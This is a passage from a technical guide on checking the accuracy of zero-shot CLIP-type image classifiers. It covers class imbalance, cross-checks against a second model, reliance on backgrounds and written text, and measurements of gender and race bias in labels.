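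Rarity is only one factor in zero-shot accuracy. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) links low accuracy to poor separation between the classes' vectors, which fits the explanation by Wang and colleagues. Training examples are also hard to count. Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?* that outsiders have no access to the training data of proprietary models, and that even in open datasets one concept can go by many names.

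Lists of weak classes also go out of date. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP-type models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but the gap was narrowing for larger models. On aircraft, Robbins, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 17% for an original CLIP model in *Will It Zero-Shot?*, while the best model in the *Clipstral* comparison reached 77.7%. The protocols differ, but not by enough to explain the 60-point difference. Rarity is a reason to check a class, but users should judge whether the class is weak from the current model's results.

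### Comparing the counts with plausible ones

Few archives are as evenly filled as ImageNet, so the user needs some other idea of what the counts should be. This might come from an earlier hand count, a museum catalogue or sales records. Suppose the biologist has 10,000 photographs, and a hand count of part of the archive suggests the following totals:

| Class | Expected | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
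| Fox | 3,000 | 4,200 | +1,200 |
| Badger | 2,000 | 900 | −1,100 |
| Dog | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Empty field | 4,000 | 3,800 | −200 |

When a class has more labels than true members, it has at least as many wrong labels as surplus ones. If the expected totals are right, the surpluses of 1,200 and 100 mean that at least 1,300 labels, or 13%, are wrong. Precision for foxes is then at most 3,000 out of 4,200, or 71%, and sensitivity for badgers is at most 45%.

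These are best cases, and the true error rate could be much higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for the bicycles photographed at night. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct. Repeating the comparison for each camera, season or time of day helps, because errors are less likely to cancel within these smaller groups.

The expected totals can also be wrong. If they come from last year and the fox population has grown since then, the extra fox labels may be correct. A researcher studying whether the population has grown therefore can't judge the labels by totals that assume it hasn't.

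The next step is to look at photographs from the classes with the most and fewest labels. For "fox", the biologist can open thirty random photographs with that label. Photographs labelled "badger" don't include the badgers the model missed, so with a CLIP-type model she can sort the whole archive by similarity to "a photo of a badger" and open the top thirty, whatever their labels. If they show badgers, the model can pick out badgers but is giving another class a higher score, and the labels on those photographs show which one. If they show something else, the class name may be the problem, and she can try a more common one. A multimodal language model gives no similarity scores to sort by, so she would have to take a sample of photographs and ask it only whether each one shows a badger.

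### Correcting the imbalance

Wang and colleagues also proposed a correction. It starts by taking the labels that CLIP gives with more than 95% confidence and using them to train a second network. As training proceeds, this network labels the remaining images itself, and the correction changes how it does so. For each class $c$, the program keeps a running average $\hat p_c$ of the probability that the network gives to that class. At first all classes have the same average, and each new batch of images shifts it a little. Before assigning a label, the program adjusts the score $f_c$ that would normally go into the softmax:

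$$\tilde f_c = f_c - \lambda \log \hat p_c$$

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises rarely predicted classes the most. The researchers set $\lambda$, the strength of the correction, to 0.5. They also changed the training loss so that a rarely predicted class must outscore the other classes by a larger margin, which trains the network to separate it better from them.

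The fox photograph had scores of 27 for fox, 25 for dog and 20 for badger. Suppose the average probabilities over the archive are 60%, 5% and 35%, in the same order. The adjusted scores are then about 27.3, 26.5 and 20.5. The photograph is still labelled a fox, but the probability drops from 88% to 68%. If the original fox and dog scores had been close enough, the adjustment would have changed the label to dog.

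On ImageNet, CLIP alone scored 59.6%. A second network trained on CLIP's confident labels scored 55.7% without the correction and 68.3% with it. Because this improvement involved training a new network, adjusting CLIP's scores alone may not bring the same improvement.

The adjustment can also distort class counts, because it favours rarely predicted classes whether CLIP neglects them or they really are rare. If 60% of the photographs do show foxes, it can change correct fox labels to dog. Wang and colleagues also improved accuracy on deliberately uneven data, but higher accuracy does not guarantee correct counts. If the user knows the class shares, distribution alignment can steer the predictions towards them. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) instead estimates the class weights from the incoming images. With any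 of these methods, the user should keep the original counts, because a correction can make counts look plausible without making them accurate.

### Asking a second model

Running a second model is another easy check. As with two wordings of a prompt, when the two labels disagree, at least one is wrong, and counting the disagreements by class shows which classes to check first. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct, because both models can make the same mistake.

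Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Take only the photographs without a fox. If the first model wrongly reports a fox in a share $p_1$ of them and the second in a share $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both report a fox in a share

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

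If two models have false-alarm rates of 15% and 20% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 3% of the photographs. Checking the photographs where they disagree then catches 80% of the better model's false alarms. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 7.3%, and checking disagreements catches only about half of the better model's false alarms.

Correlations of that size are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open language models judge whether statements were true, and trained simple classifiers to read the answer from each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models'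 individual error rates mattered more than their families.

Models share errors partly because their training data is similar, even when their developers collected it separately. Udandarao and colleagues compared four image-text training sets of very different sizes and origins, and found that the correlations between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. A concept that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in others. Parashar and colleagues saw the effect on ImageNet, where CLIP and Meta's MetaCLIP had weak classes similar to OpenCLIP's, even though the developers of those two models had tried to balance the training data.

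Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

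Repeating a run with the same model is an even weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), multimodal models had to follow paths in a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, even though a huge number of sequences were possible.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that a label is correct. *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) compared which images an ImageNet classifier and CLIP treated as similar, and found that the classifier was more accurate where the two matched. It is reasonable to check disagreements first, but not to skip the cases where the models agree.

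Yes-or-no questions allow a stricter test. If a photograph shows one animal and two models both answer yes to "Is it a fox?" and to "Is it a dog?", they must share at least one mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite statements in this way to calculate a minimum rate of shared error without reference labels. The method misses consistent mistakes, such as both models answering yes to "fox" and no to "dog" when the animal is a dog.

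### Predicting accuracy without labels

Researchers have also tried to predict a model's accuracy before anyone labels a test set. *LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for predicting accuracy from a text description of the task. Robbins and colleagues also used generated images, twenty for each class, and measured how well the model's vectors for these images matched the class's own name and how distinct they were from the nearest other class.

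With CLIP, the rank correlation between this score and each class's real accuracy was 0.79 for car models and 0.77 for birds. It was lower for ImageNet (0.50) and for ObjectNet (0.25), whose photographs show objects in odd positions. Scores based on text alone did worse on most datasets.

The failures came from generated pictures that did not match the real photographs. For the aircraft called "Tornado", the generator drew storms, so the method predicted poor accuracy for a class that CLIP recognised well. For "apple pie", it drew textbook pies, while many of the real photographs showed small pastries or deconstructed desserts, and CLIP did much worse than predicted. Blurred night-time photographs from a wildlife camera could cause the same problem. Rare classes are another problem, since Parashar and colleagues found that image generators also fail to draw the night snake. A user should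 therefore look at the generated pictures before trusting the score.

Other methods use the real images. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, rank CLIP-type models by comparing how the class names and the unlabelled images are arranged in each model's vector space. This can help in choosing a model, but it does not estimate how often that model is wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimates accuracy from how much the agreement between models changes on new data, but it needs labelled data from a related source and a sufficiently varied set of models trained further on that data. The relationship it relies on did not hold for tissue images from different hospitals.

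Vorster and colleagues predicted a model's overall accuracy on a dataset using only one labelled image per class. For each class, a language model wrote one fitting caption and five misleading ones, and they based the prediction on the similarities between the images and captions. On five datasets kept aside for testing, predicted and real accuracy had a correlation of 0.96. But three of the datasets had accuracies above 80% and the other two below 40%, so telling the easy tasks from the hard ones was enough for a high correlation. The typical error was about ten percentage points. For diseased bean leaves, the method predicted 26% and the real accuracy was 40%. They tested only one model, an OpenCLIP model. The method also predicts accuracy only for a whole dataset, so it can't show which classes are failing.

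## Testing for reliance on backgrounds, nearby objects and written text

Class counts describe a class as a whole, so they can match expectations even if the model relies partly on the trees and so labels foxes well in woodland but badly on roads.

Training on captions encourages this, just as it can link open water to "fishing boat". Suppose woodland appears in 80% of the web pictures with "fox" in the caption and in 10% of those with "dog". Trees in a picture then multiply the odds of "fox" against "dog" by eight, whatever the animal looks like. With the scale at 100, this factor of eight corresponds to a cosine similarity difference of (ln 8)/100 ≈ 0.021. The biologist's photograph was only 0.02 closer to "fox" than to "dog", so trees alone could account for its label.

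This shortcut improves matching on web images. But a fixed camera in a wood photographs every animal, including dogs, in front of trees. The trees then don't help identify the species, but they still raise the image's similarity to "fox". Zero-shot use has no later training stage to correct this, though such training might not correct it either. Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP resisted shortcuts better than linear classifiers did.

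### A better ImageNet score is little protection

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published a test of 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured general accuracy on ImageNet and reliance on shortcuts on two other datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the model sorts celebrity portraits into blond and non-blond. The shortcut is gender, and blond men are typically the group with the lowest accuracy. In UrbanCars, the test with the pasted cars, the model decides whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The shortcuts are the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

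The table shows the rank correlations across models. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the score is worst-group accuracy.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Large models often differ from small ones in ways other than size, so the researchers also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet, where it did better in 25 pairs, but lost 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, so the average loss does not mean that larger models are reliably worse. The changes on UrbanCars were erratic. In one SigLIP 2 series, ImageNet accuracy rose with size from 79.3% to 82.3% to 84.5%, while worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then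 recovered to 50.4%.

Someone choosing between leading models faces the same problem. The two models mentioned earlier were a SigLIP model and MetaCLIP 2-bigG, which had nearly equal ImageNet scores but worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on UrbanCars. The largest SigLIP 2 beat both by about two points on ImageNet and scored 73.6% on UrbanCars.

UrbanCars has only two classes, so guessing would be right half the time, and an accuracy of 31.2% means that something biases the model towards the wrong answer. That could be the surroundings, but a model that called most cars urban regardless of background would also score below 50% on country cars. Comparing the groups gives better evidence of reliance on context. Across the 194 models, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the nearby object fitted the car, and 0.16 when both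 conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make more use of context, which helps only when the context fits.

More training data helped more consistently, although labels attached to faces need a separate test. Data quality matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered sets of about two billion pairs to curation alone. Yet in the same results, models trained on DataComp's filtered set of about a billion pairs averaged 62.0%, the same as those trained on an unfiltered set of that size. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP set of 400 million pairs averaged only 47.5%. These averages also cover different model designs, so the word "curated" in a model's description is not enough reason to trust the model.

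The UrbanCars images are composites, so a worst-group accuracy of 31% on them doesn't predict the error rate on real street photographs. The overall pattern held when the researchers repeated the tests with 80 prompt templates, with correlations with model size of 0.68, 0.49 and 0.19. Six models ranked in the top 20 on both shortcut tests, including a small SigLIP 2 model with only 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

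### Animals in unusual places

CounterAnimal, a test from 2024, instead uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), poor and ambiguous pictures were removed by hand and the rest were split by background. A polar bear on snow belongs to the common set and a polar bear on grass to the uncommon one. CLIP-type models do worse on the uncommon set, which suggests but doesn't prove that they rely on backgrounds such as snow.

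Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested that conclusion by removing the background, which should have closed the gap if the background caused it. They cut out each animal, put it on a grey background and enlarged it to fill the frame. For an original CLIP model, the gap between the two sets shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. For AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the whole picture and a mask showing where the object is, it shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2. The researchers conclude that the uncommon pictures may simply be harder, by about 8 to 10 points. The background may not account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared with the original CLIP model, since the cut-outs also made the animals larger.

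Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at which part of the picture produced each wrong label. They blocked one region at a time inside the model, measured how far the similarity to the predicted class fell, and compared the most important regions with the outline of the animal. The CLIP model they studied mislabelled 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the uncommon set. The background drove 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the uncommon set, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in each set. On these figures, the background explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

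This method probably understates the role of the background. When two animals look alike, their similarity scores are close, so a small contribution from the grass can decide between them. The method would attribute that error to the animal because the animal supplies most of the similarity. The background's share of the gap therefore remains uncertain, at about a tenth by one method and up to 43% by the other. Both studies show that a drop in accuracy does not prove that a model relies on the background. A model can also rely on the background and still give the correct label, as CLIP did when it identified one water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the water around it.

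Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi therefore built COVAR, a set of controlled variants. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 different backgrounds. From each result they made further versions that changed the object's size, position or orientation, or the viewpoint. Changing only the background lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of this drop may come from the editing itself, because the comparison was with unedited photographs.

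Shrinking the objects lowered accuracy even more. The best of the 18 models fell from 65.2% on the new backgrounds to 39.3% when the objects were also smaller, and the share of its errors due to the background rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. This suggests that the biologist should put distant animals in a separate group.

### Words in the picture

Written words can also act as a shortcut. On the web, a photograph of a jar marked "honey" often has a caption that mentions honey, so an encoder that responds to the letters will match more images to their captions correctly. But it can also cause the image to be classified by a word in the picture instead of the object beside it.

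*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured the effect of written text using photographs of objects beside handwritten words. Nine people contributed pictures, with different phones, handwriting and surroundings. Each scene also exists without the word and with a digitally added one, which isolates the effect of the writing. Across 99 models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) recount in *Not What You Asked For*. *Real-world Typographic Attack* (2025), the project page from BLISS, the Berlin group behind the test, adds that larger writing had a stronger effect and that model size alone did not correlate with robustness. In multimodal language models, a larger language component reduced the effect.

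Pictures can contain misleading words that nobody put there on purpose. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, found that a component of CLIP that responds to writing was active on ordinary ImageNet photographs with watermarks or copyright tags. They also tested a CLIP-type model for skin lesions, and misleading words on the pictures lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%.

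Many wildlife cameras print a strip with the date and temperature on every picture. If the strip also includes the site name, and one site is called Badger Wood, the biologist may overcount badgers at that site only.

### Objects away from the centre

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP-type models often miss objects away from the centre of a picture. They tested 17 models on 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. For each photograph, the model chose between four descriptions, one of which named both the object and the furniture. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre of the picture. All 17 models did worse when the object was under or beside the furniture, by 17.5 to 56.0 percentage points. One OpenCLIP model's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.0%.

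Such photographs also differ in ways other than the object's position. When the researchers placed small images of a fixed size on a plain texture, average accuracy over four models was 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% near the edge. Object size probably explains part of the larger gap in the photographs, although the models recognised few of these tiny images in either position, which left less room for a gap.

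Chew and colleagues trace the bias to the step where the encoder condenses the image into one vector. In the models they examined, this step draws mostly on the centre of the image. Other parts of the network still hold information about the object at the edge, but little of it reaches the final vector.

Cropping is a separate problem. OpenCLIP's standard preprocessing keeps only the central square of a picture, so a 16:9 photograph loses 44% of its width, and a fox near the edge may be cut out. Chew and colleagues checked that every object remained visible in their photographs. Users should also check some of their own pictures after preprocessing.

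### Crossing each class with each shortcut

To find out whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut, the user crosses the class with it and measures accuracy in every combination. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives an example for the original CLIP. Its test set, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds pasted onto both kinds of background. The figures are percentages correct:

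| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Land bird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

The four cells average 87.0%, but the figure to report is the worst, 70.1%. The model does worse on both kinds of bird when the background is wrong, as expected from a background shortcut. A model that merely tended to predict "land bird" would do well across the bottom row and badly across the top row.

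The biologist might group her photographs by animal (fox or dog), background (woodland or road) and distance (near or far), which makes eight cells. Each cell needs enough photographs with reference labels to give the precision she wants. Some cells, perhaps dogs in woodland, will be nearly empty. To fill them, she should search by camera location and time, which is safer than searching with the model under test. The model would mainly find the dogs it recognises, so its accuracy in that cell would look too high.

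If accuracy differs between cells, she can repeat the test with the background masked in grey. Suppose the model finds 90% of the foxes in woodland but only 60% of those on roads. If the figures become 88% and 84% after masking, the surroundings caused most of the gap. If they become 88% and 62%, the road photographs are harder for some other reason, such as headlights or motion blur. Her fox counts are unreliable in both cases, but which remedies could work depends on the cause.

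She can also mask the animal and keep the background. A CLIP-type model still assigns one of the classes to the masked image, so a single "fox" label is weak evidence that the model relies on the background. But if the labels are mostly "fox" in woodland and mostly "dog" on roads, the background is influencing them.

Testing for the influence of text takes less work because it needs no reference labels. The user runs a text detector over the archive, blurs whatever it finds, classifies the pictures again and counts the labels that change. Blurring an equally large area without text shows how many labels change from the blurring alone. Hufe and colleagues blurred the text in a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words added. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 68.5% for the smallest of five models and from 61.9% to 80.8% for the largest. On pictures without the added words, blurring changed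 accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The user can therefore leave the text blurred unless the classes depend on writing, as they might for shop fronts.

### Repairs that need no training

Masking the background can also improve accuracy, but the result depends on choosing the right object to keep. Rubinstein and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of an original CLIP model on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, but they used the correct label to choose the object. Choosing it automatically raised accuracy to only 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, a test with swapped backgrounds, the automatic method lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

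Other repairs change the model's internal calculations. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the image vectors into components, removes those that represent backgrounds, and reports a 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy on one dataset. Hufe and colleagues switched off the parts of CLIP that pass information about written words to the final vector. This raised accuracy by up to 22 points on pictures with misleading words in their ImageNet test, and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary pictures. However, the repaired models were 8 to 30 points worse at recognising words, so they would be poorly suited to sorting pictures by the text in them.

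*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that improved accuracy by 8 to 36 points across five CLIP models and four test sets. The models still chose the written word for 7% to 31% of the pictures, depending on the model and test set. The method was also applied to the image encoders of seven multimodal language models, where it raised each model's accuracy by less than two points on average.

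After any repair, the user needs to rerun the whole test, including the cells that were fine before and some ordinary pictures. The 2023 UrbanCars paper warned that reducing one shortcut can amplify another. A repair can also worsen the problem it was meant to fix. Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around detected objects to counter the centre bias. This raised accuracy on objects away from the centre by an average of 7.7 points across 17 models, but lowered it from 31.9% to 21.8% for the smaller of the two original CLIP models.

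## Testing which labels are attached to people of different gender, race and age

Suppose a newspaper uses a model to label 10,000 portraits from its archive, and the possible labels include "nurse", "executive" and "criminal". A person's face doesn't show whether such a label is correct, so the newspaper can't measure the labels' accuracy. It can only measure how often the model assigns each label to people of different gender, race and age.

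Nothing in a face justifies labelling men "criminal" more often than women. The label "nurse" is slightly different, because a photo can contain real evidence for it, such as a uniform or a hospital ward. If a model gives that label to men and women at different rates in an ordinary photo archive, the difference may partly reflect who was photographed at work. Test sets of cropped faces remove most of that evidence, so a difference there is easier to attribute to the model.

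### Three ways to measure a difference

The simplest measure is the label rate, the share of a group's portraits that get a given label. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, give the example of a model that labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals. They report the relative gap, (0.12 − 0.08)/0.08 = 0.5, rather than the difference of four percentage points, so Black men get the label 50% more often. With more than two groups, they calculate this gap for every pair and take the average.

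Relative gaps can mislead when a label is rare. On FairFace, the balanced set of portraits that Agarwal and colleagues used, the larger of two original CLIP models gave crime-related labels to 13% of people, with a relative gap between the genders of 0.23. An OpenCLIP model of the same size gave them to 3%, with a gap of 2.18. If each gap applies to the crime-related labels taken together, the rates were roughly 12% and 14% for CLIP, and 1.4% and 4.6% for OpenCLIP. Before rounding, the difference is about three points in both cases. The relative gaps alone make OpenCLIP look far worse, although it gave crime-related labels to far fewer people, so it is best to report the rates themselves.

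Label rates depend on the class list. An association score doesn't, because it uses the similarities directly. For a label $c$, a set $F$ of pictures of women and a set $M$ of pictures of men, it is

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

If pictures of women have an average similarity of 0.215 to "nurse", pictures of men average 0.205, and the standard deviation over all the pictures is 0.02, the score is 0.5. This score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many labels differ. With a logit scale of 100, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of "nurse" by about 2.7, which changes the label only if the similarities for "nurse" and another class were already close.

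When people search an archive, the top results matter most. If a group makes up a share $q$ of the archive and a share $q_k$ of the top $k$ results for a word, a common measure of skew is $\ln(q_k/q)$, which is zero when the two shares are equal. In a balanced set with seven races and two genders, each combination makes up about 7% of the pictures. If Middle Eastern men made up 50 of the top 100 results, their share would be seven times their share of the set, a skew of about 1.95.

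Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, searched FairFace with 374 words and found that CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men for "terrorist". OpenCLIP linked "homemaker" to women, and to Indian women far more than to other women. Comparing all men with all women, or all Indians with everyone else, would have obscured how much stronger the link was for Indian women.

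### The dispute over scale

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) found that a larger training set strengthened such associations. They compared models of one design, ViT-L/14, trained on different data. Two of the training sets came from LAION, a public collection of web images and their captions. LAION-400M has about 400 million image-caption pairs and LAION-2B has about 2.3 billion.

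The test pictures were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects chose their own race and gender from a list. The subjects all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression, against a white background. The class list contained the seven crime-related and non-human classes from Agarwal and colleagues' FairFace test, plus "human being". The table gives the percentage of portraits with each top label.

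| Training data | "Human being", everyone | "Criminal", Black women | "Criminal", Black men | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4 | 22.1 | 20.4 | 75.3 |
| LAION-400M | 18.6 | 21.2 | 14.0 | 73.9 |
| LAION-2B | 9.4 | 41.3 | 77.4 | 75.4 |

With the larger LAION set, the share of people labelled "human being" halved, while the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose more than fivefold. The average probability for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women. ImageNet accuracy improved by 1.5 points, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the model that labelled most Black men "criminal".

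These jumps may reflect only a small change inside the model. For a single portrait, going from 22% to 65% takes a shift of only about 0.019 in cosine similarity relative to the other classes. This doesn't make the effect on stored labels less serious, but modest changes to the set-up could change the result a lot.

A change of model size was enough. In a follow-up, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 models on the same faces. For the large ViT-L models, moving to the bigger dataset raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. For the smaller ViT-B models, it lowered the probability by 20% and 47%. (These are probably percentage points, since the share in the earlier test rose by 63 points for Black men.)

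Many of the fourteen models were near-duplicates, such as the same model saved one training round apart, so the test was narrower than the count implies. Only three designs were available with both amounts of data. The claim that more data produces more "criminal" labels is therefore based on one large design, and the results from two smaller designs contradict it.

The class list is another weak point. "Human being" was the only acceptable answer, and people rarely write that phrase under a photograph. Agarwal and colleagues had already removed most of the offensive labels for young children by adding "child" to the class list. In the 2023 paper, Birhane and colleagues concede that other class names, another template or another architecture could easily reverse their results. They reply that they made the most standard choices at every step and still got these labels. That is a good reason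 to distrust the standard set-up, but it doesn't establish a law about how the amount of data affects the labels.

The two LAION sets differed in filtering as well as size. The smaller set included only image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, while the larger one used a threshold of 0.28. A language model flagged 0.30% of captions in the smaller set and 0.34% in the larger as hateful, targeted or aggressive. Batch size and training length may also have affected the results.

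The racial disparity is better supported than the effect of scale. In the follow-up, the label "criminal" had the highest probabilities for Black and Latino faces at both dataset sizes. For example, a ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M gave the label a probability of 66% for Black faces, 52% for Latino, 37% for White and 24% for Asian.

### Different data, different groups

A test of two other large models gives a different picture. *DataComp* (2023), the paper behind the filtered datasets of that name, repeated the FairFace experiment with race-and-gender classes such as "black woman" on the list. It tested the non-human and crime-related classes separately. Non-human labels had almost disappeared, with a rate of at most 0.1% in any racial group (and 0.2% on a second set of faces, UTKFace). Crime-related labels had not. One model had trained on web images with blurred faces, the other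 on the same pool plus four outside sources in which faces were visible. The figures are percentages of each group given a crime-related label:

| FairFace category | Web pool only | With four outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Latino | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Indian | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| East Asian | 8.6 | 30.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| Black | 4.4 | 18.4 |

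Adding the outside sources moved Southeast Asian faces from near the bottom to the top. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's size. The cause might be the new captions, the unblurred faces or both.

White faces had the highest rate in the web-pool model and Black faces the lowest, which also conflicts with the Chicago results. One possible reason, suggested earlier for the original CLIP, is that "white man" competes only weakly with "criminal" because captions seldom mention that someone is White. This could not have affected the Chicago test, which had no race classes. The models and photographs also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test. Still, a claim that a model "associates crime with" some group is incomplete without the class list.

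The same two models also misclassified people's gender. The web-pool model classified 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17.0% of Southeast Asian men in FairFace as women, compared with 8.7% of White men. It classified at least 94% of women correctly in every racial group. On UTKFace it misclassified 26.9% of Asian men but 4.6% of Black men, so the differences between racial groups depended on the photographs. The outside sources reduced errors for men but raised the error rate for Black women on FairFace from 4.6% to 10.8%.

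If the newspaper uses a CLIP-type model to sort its portraits by gender before comparing label rates, the model might misclassify a fifth of the Black men as women, and the comparison would then be wrong.

Studies from 2025 suggest that the source of the training data also affects bias. Al Sahili and colleagues compared models trained with the same method. Among the larger models trained on 400 million image-text pairs, the relative gender gap in crime-related labels was 0.23 for OpenAI's CLIP and 2.18 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION data. On PATA, a set of photos of people in various scenes, the gaps were 0.20 and 3.10. But for the smaller models on FairFace, the order was reversed, with gaps of 1.19 for CLIP and 0.45 for OpenCLIP. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised the gender gap in three of four comparisons and the race gap in three of four.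 These results suggest that the data source matters, but they vary too much to show that it always matters more than size.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence by comparing 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. The researchers gave each picture or word an association score, which is its average similarity to pleasant things minus its average similarity to unpleasant things. The family of training data predicted the scores, but model size, design and the amount of data did not once the researchers had accounted for the dataset. Models trained on data from the automatic filter DFN scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced names with a generic word for a person.

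The regression behind that 0.61 pooled tests about people with tests of whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, so the figure should not be read as a measure of prejudice. A better model should score higher on the tests that don't involve people, and it did. In the set-up closest to zero-shot classification, which compares pictures of people with words, the average scores for race and age ran against the usual stereotypes, with pictures of Black people and of older people closer to pleasant words. A model with such scores can still label a Black man a criminal, because an association with pleasant words doesn't rule out an association with "criminal".

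Dataset size may still matter for subtler judgements. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on more data associated faces with traits more as people do. Only models trained on the largest dataset reproduced human impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness and sexuality. This is compatible with the fall in non-human labels, because more data can make a model better at recognising every face as human and also lead it to reproduce what people tend to assume about certain faces.

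### What the captions explain

Measuring how much of this comes directly from the training data requires knowing who is in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labeled the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in that dataset. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

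In pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the dataset would suggest. Black people appeared 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. These figures make the result for "terrorist" in the search test much less surprising.

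The researchers then took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations. For each word, they took the pictures that had it in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with the word's association score in a CLIP model trained on the same dataset. In a linear fit, the share explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the scores, depending on which pictures they used to measure CLIP. Results were similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for a list with more general adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

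The fit is a correlation, because Girrbach and colleagues did not change the captions and retrain the model. A causal reading is still plausible. If "nurse" mostly accompanies pictures of women, CLIP's training would tend to place the word close to those pictures.

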